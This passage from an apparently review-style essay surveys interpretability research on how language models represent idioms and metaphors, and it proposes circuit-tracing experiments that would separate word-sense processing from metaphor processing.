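| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

The scores are highest when the two words belong to the same idiom. Gomes concludes that the head matches the words of each phrase along a direction specific to that phrase and has no general direction for idioms.

His account still doesn't meet the full standard. He measured similarity at an intermediate layer rather than in the model's output. He left the MLPs untouched, although he considers them crucial for converting the literal meaning into the figurative one. He also simplified the final circuits to make them readable, but the simplified circuits generally no longer reproduce the model's behaviour. Oh and colleagues cover the MLPs and the output but don't trace the connections between individual components, so there is still no complete circuit even for idioms.

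### Why a fixed phrase is easier to trace

Metaphors are harder to isolate than idioms. Changing one word can remove an idiom while barely changing the literal meaning. For example, "a slice of cake" is literally almost the same as "a piece of cake" but doesn't mean "easy". A similar change to a metaphor leaves it intact, as "The attorney is a shark" means much the same as "The lawyer is a shark". A change that does remove the metaphor, such as replacing "lawyer" with "fish", also changes what the sentence is about, so path patching would pick up every component that responds to the change of subject.

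An idiom also has a stored meaning that a researcher can write down in advance. Gomes could use "That was easy" as a target because English speakers agree on the paraphrase. But the metaphor "The lawyer is a shark" could mean that the lawyer is ruthless, greedy or quick to sense weakness, and each paraphrase might lead to a somewhat different circuit.

The head in layer 2 can match "bucket" with "kicked" because the model has encountered the pair many times in training. There is probably no such match for a novel metaphor such as "The bear is a whale". The model has to combine what it knows about the two words, and it may well use different components for different metaphors.

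The figurative meaning of idioms appears within about the first fifth of both networks, while most estimates for metaphor fall between a quarter and half of the way through. This is consistent with models retrieving the meaning of an idiom but working out the meaning of a metaphor. However, the models and methods differ too much for this to be more than a hint.

Conventional metaphors fall between idioms and novel metaphors. Dictionaries list "ruthless person" as a sense of "shark", so a model could retrieve that meaning much as it retrieves the meaning of an idiom. Conventional metaphors are the obvious place to start looking for a circuit, though finding one would reveal little about novel metaphors.

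### Reasons that the researchers give

Li and colleagues explain that their methods need short, uniform sentences and models that perform the task well. In uniform sentences, the same kind of word appears in the same position, so researchers can attribute the effect of a patch to a particular token. They therefore removed idioms, multi-clause descriptions and long narrative sentences, such as one about a painting with the creativity of Rembrandt and Picasso "getting their paintings married".

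High accuracy matters because patching starts from two correct answers. If the model labels both "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" as literal, there is no difference to trace. Li and colleagues therefore dropped a dataset of verbs and all the models without instruction tuning. The loss is considerable because verbs are common in the metaphor datasets and much of the work on circuits uses models without instruction tuning, such as GPT-2 Small.

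They also point out that a metaphor can extend over several sentences or a whole text. A speech might call the economy a ship in its opening line and mention storms, a captain and a harbour over the next ten paragraphs. There would then be no single token to patch, and a small change would not make the speech literal.

Zeng and colleagues note that they did not examine what the MLPs of later words do with the information that attention brings them, and they suggest using sparse autoencoders to find out. This omission could be serious, since the idiom results show that switching off early MLPs was about as damaging as switching off early attention. Zeng and colleagues also expect the circuits to vary with a model's architecture, size and training, so a circuit found in one Gemma model might not exist in a Llama model.

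Chakrabarti and colleagues think the methods themselves are limited, because patching, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing show what individual components do but not how the computation is organised across layers. This seems an unfair description of circuit tracing, since a circuit consists largely of connections between layers. The objection is stronger if metaphor depends on many weak contributions. A hundred connections that each raised Gomes's similarity score by 0.003 would all fall below his threshold, even though together they could raise it by 0.3.

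Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that switching off a component can put the model into an unnatural state, as strong steering can, so the damage may not reflect what the component normally does.

### Other likely reasons

The lack of a single correct next word is probably another obstacle, although the metaphor researchers don't mention it. The prompt about Mary and John has one right answer, while a text about a lawyer who is a shark could continue in many ways. Oh and colleagues describe this problem for idioms, and they built their two sets of 20 words to get around it. Gomes similarly measures an intermediate layer because the next word may not reflect the meaning at all.

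This obstacle can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have found circuits for other open-ended uses of language. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) traces how models handle discourse relations, the links between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast. It gives the model a counterfactual version of a text and measures how far each internal connection from the original run restores the original continuation. Researchers could apply the same procedure to metaphor by using the choice between "aggressive" and "gentle".

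The amount of computation required is not a convincing reason for the lack of circuit-level accounts either. Edge attribution patching can estimate the effects of all the roughly quarter of a million possible connections among Gemma 2 9B's 672 heads and 42 MLPs from two forward passes and one backward pass. This is much faster than testing each connection with a separate run. The estimates rely on a linear approximation, so the researcher would still need to confirm the most important connections by actual patching.

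A more serious problem may be that models don't show a clean enough behaviour to trace. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's inference results depend partly on how many words two sentences share, so a circuit traced on that task might compare wording rather than interpret metaphor. They also found that smaller models were close to random guessing without examples in the prompt but improved easily with them. Small models are the most convenient to trace, but a circuit traced with examples in the prompt would include the components that learn the task from those examples. Separating these from the components that interpret the metaphor would take further controls.

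### Whether metaphor has a circuit of its own

Language models may have no circuit specific to metaphor. Most metaphors in ordinary text are established senses of common words, like "won" in "We won the argument", and a model could choose between the senses of "won" the same way it chooses between the animal and the wooden club for "bat". If so, the missing account is of how models choose word senses in general, which would include metaphor.

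Zeng and colleagues' work can be read this way, because they treat metaphor as a convenient test case for how models handle ambiguous words. Gomes observes that Gemma 2 2B has only eight attention heads per layer, so each must serve many purposes. He also found that attention to words like "the" in an idiom is probably shared with the processing of ordinary noun phrases. Chakrabarti and colleagues leave open whether the effect they measure is specific to metaphor, and propose to test this by applying their measure to irony, metonymy and words with several senses.

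Researchers could decide between the views by tracing how the same model interprets ambiguous words and metaphors. "The animal is a bat" and "The stick is a bat" have the same form as "The lawyer is a shark" and "The fish is a shark", and in both pairs the subject determines how to interpret the last word. They would trace one circuit for each pair, using many examples of each kind. The circuits will overlap somewhat because every task of this form needs attention heads that carry information to the end of the prompt. They would therefore first exclude the parts that the model also needs for an unambiguous sentence, such as "The lawyer is a Canadian". Then they would switch off the rest of each circuit and measure the damage to both abilities.

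| Parts switched off | Result if the machinery is shared | Result if metaphor has its own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Word-sense circuit | Both abilities suffer about equally | Mainly the choice between senses of "bat" suffers |
| Metaphor circuit | Both abilities suffer about equally | Mainly the reading of "shark" suffers |

Models could rely on the word-sense circuit more for conventional metaphors than for novel ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a psychological theory, the career of metaphor, which predicts that people understand a conventional metaphor by assigning the subject to a category, such as ruthless people, but understand a novel one by aligning the structure of the two domains. If models work similarly, switching off the word-sense circuit should impair their understanding of "The lawyer is a shark" much more than of "The bear is a whale". The components that still handle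 the whale sentence would then be the best candidates for a circuit specific to metaphor.
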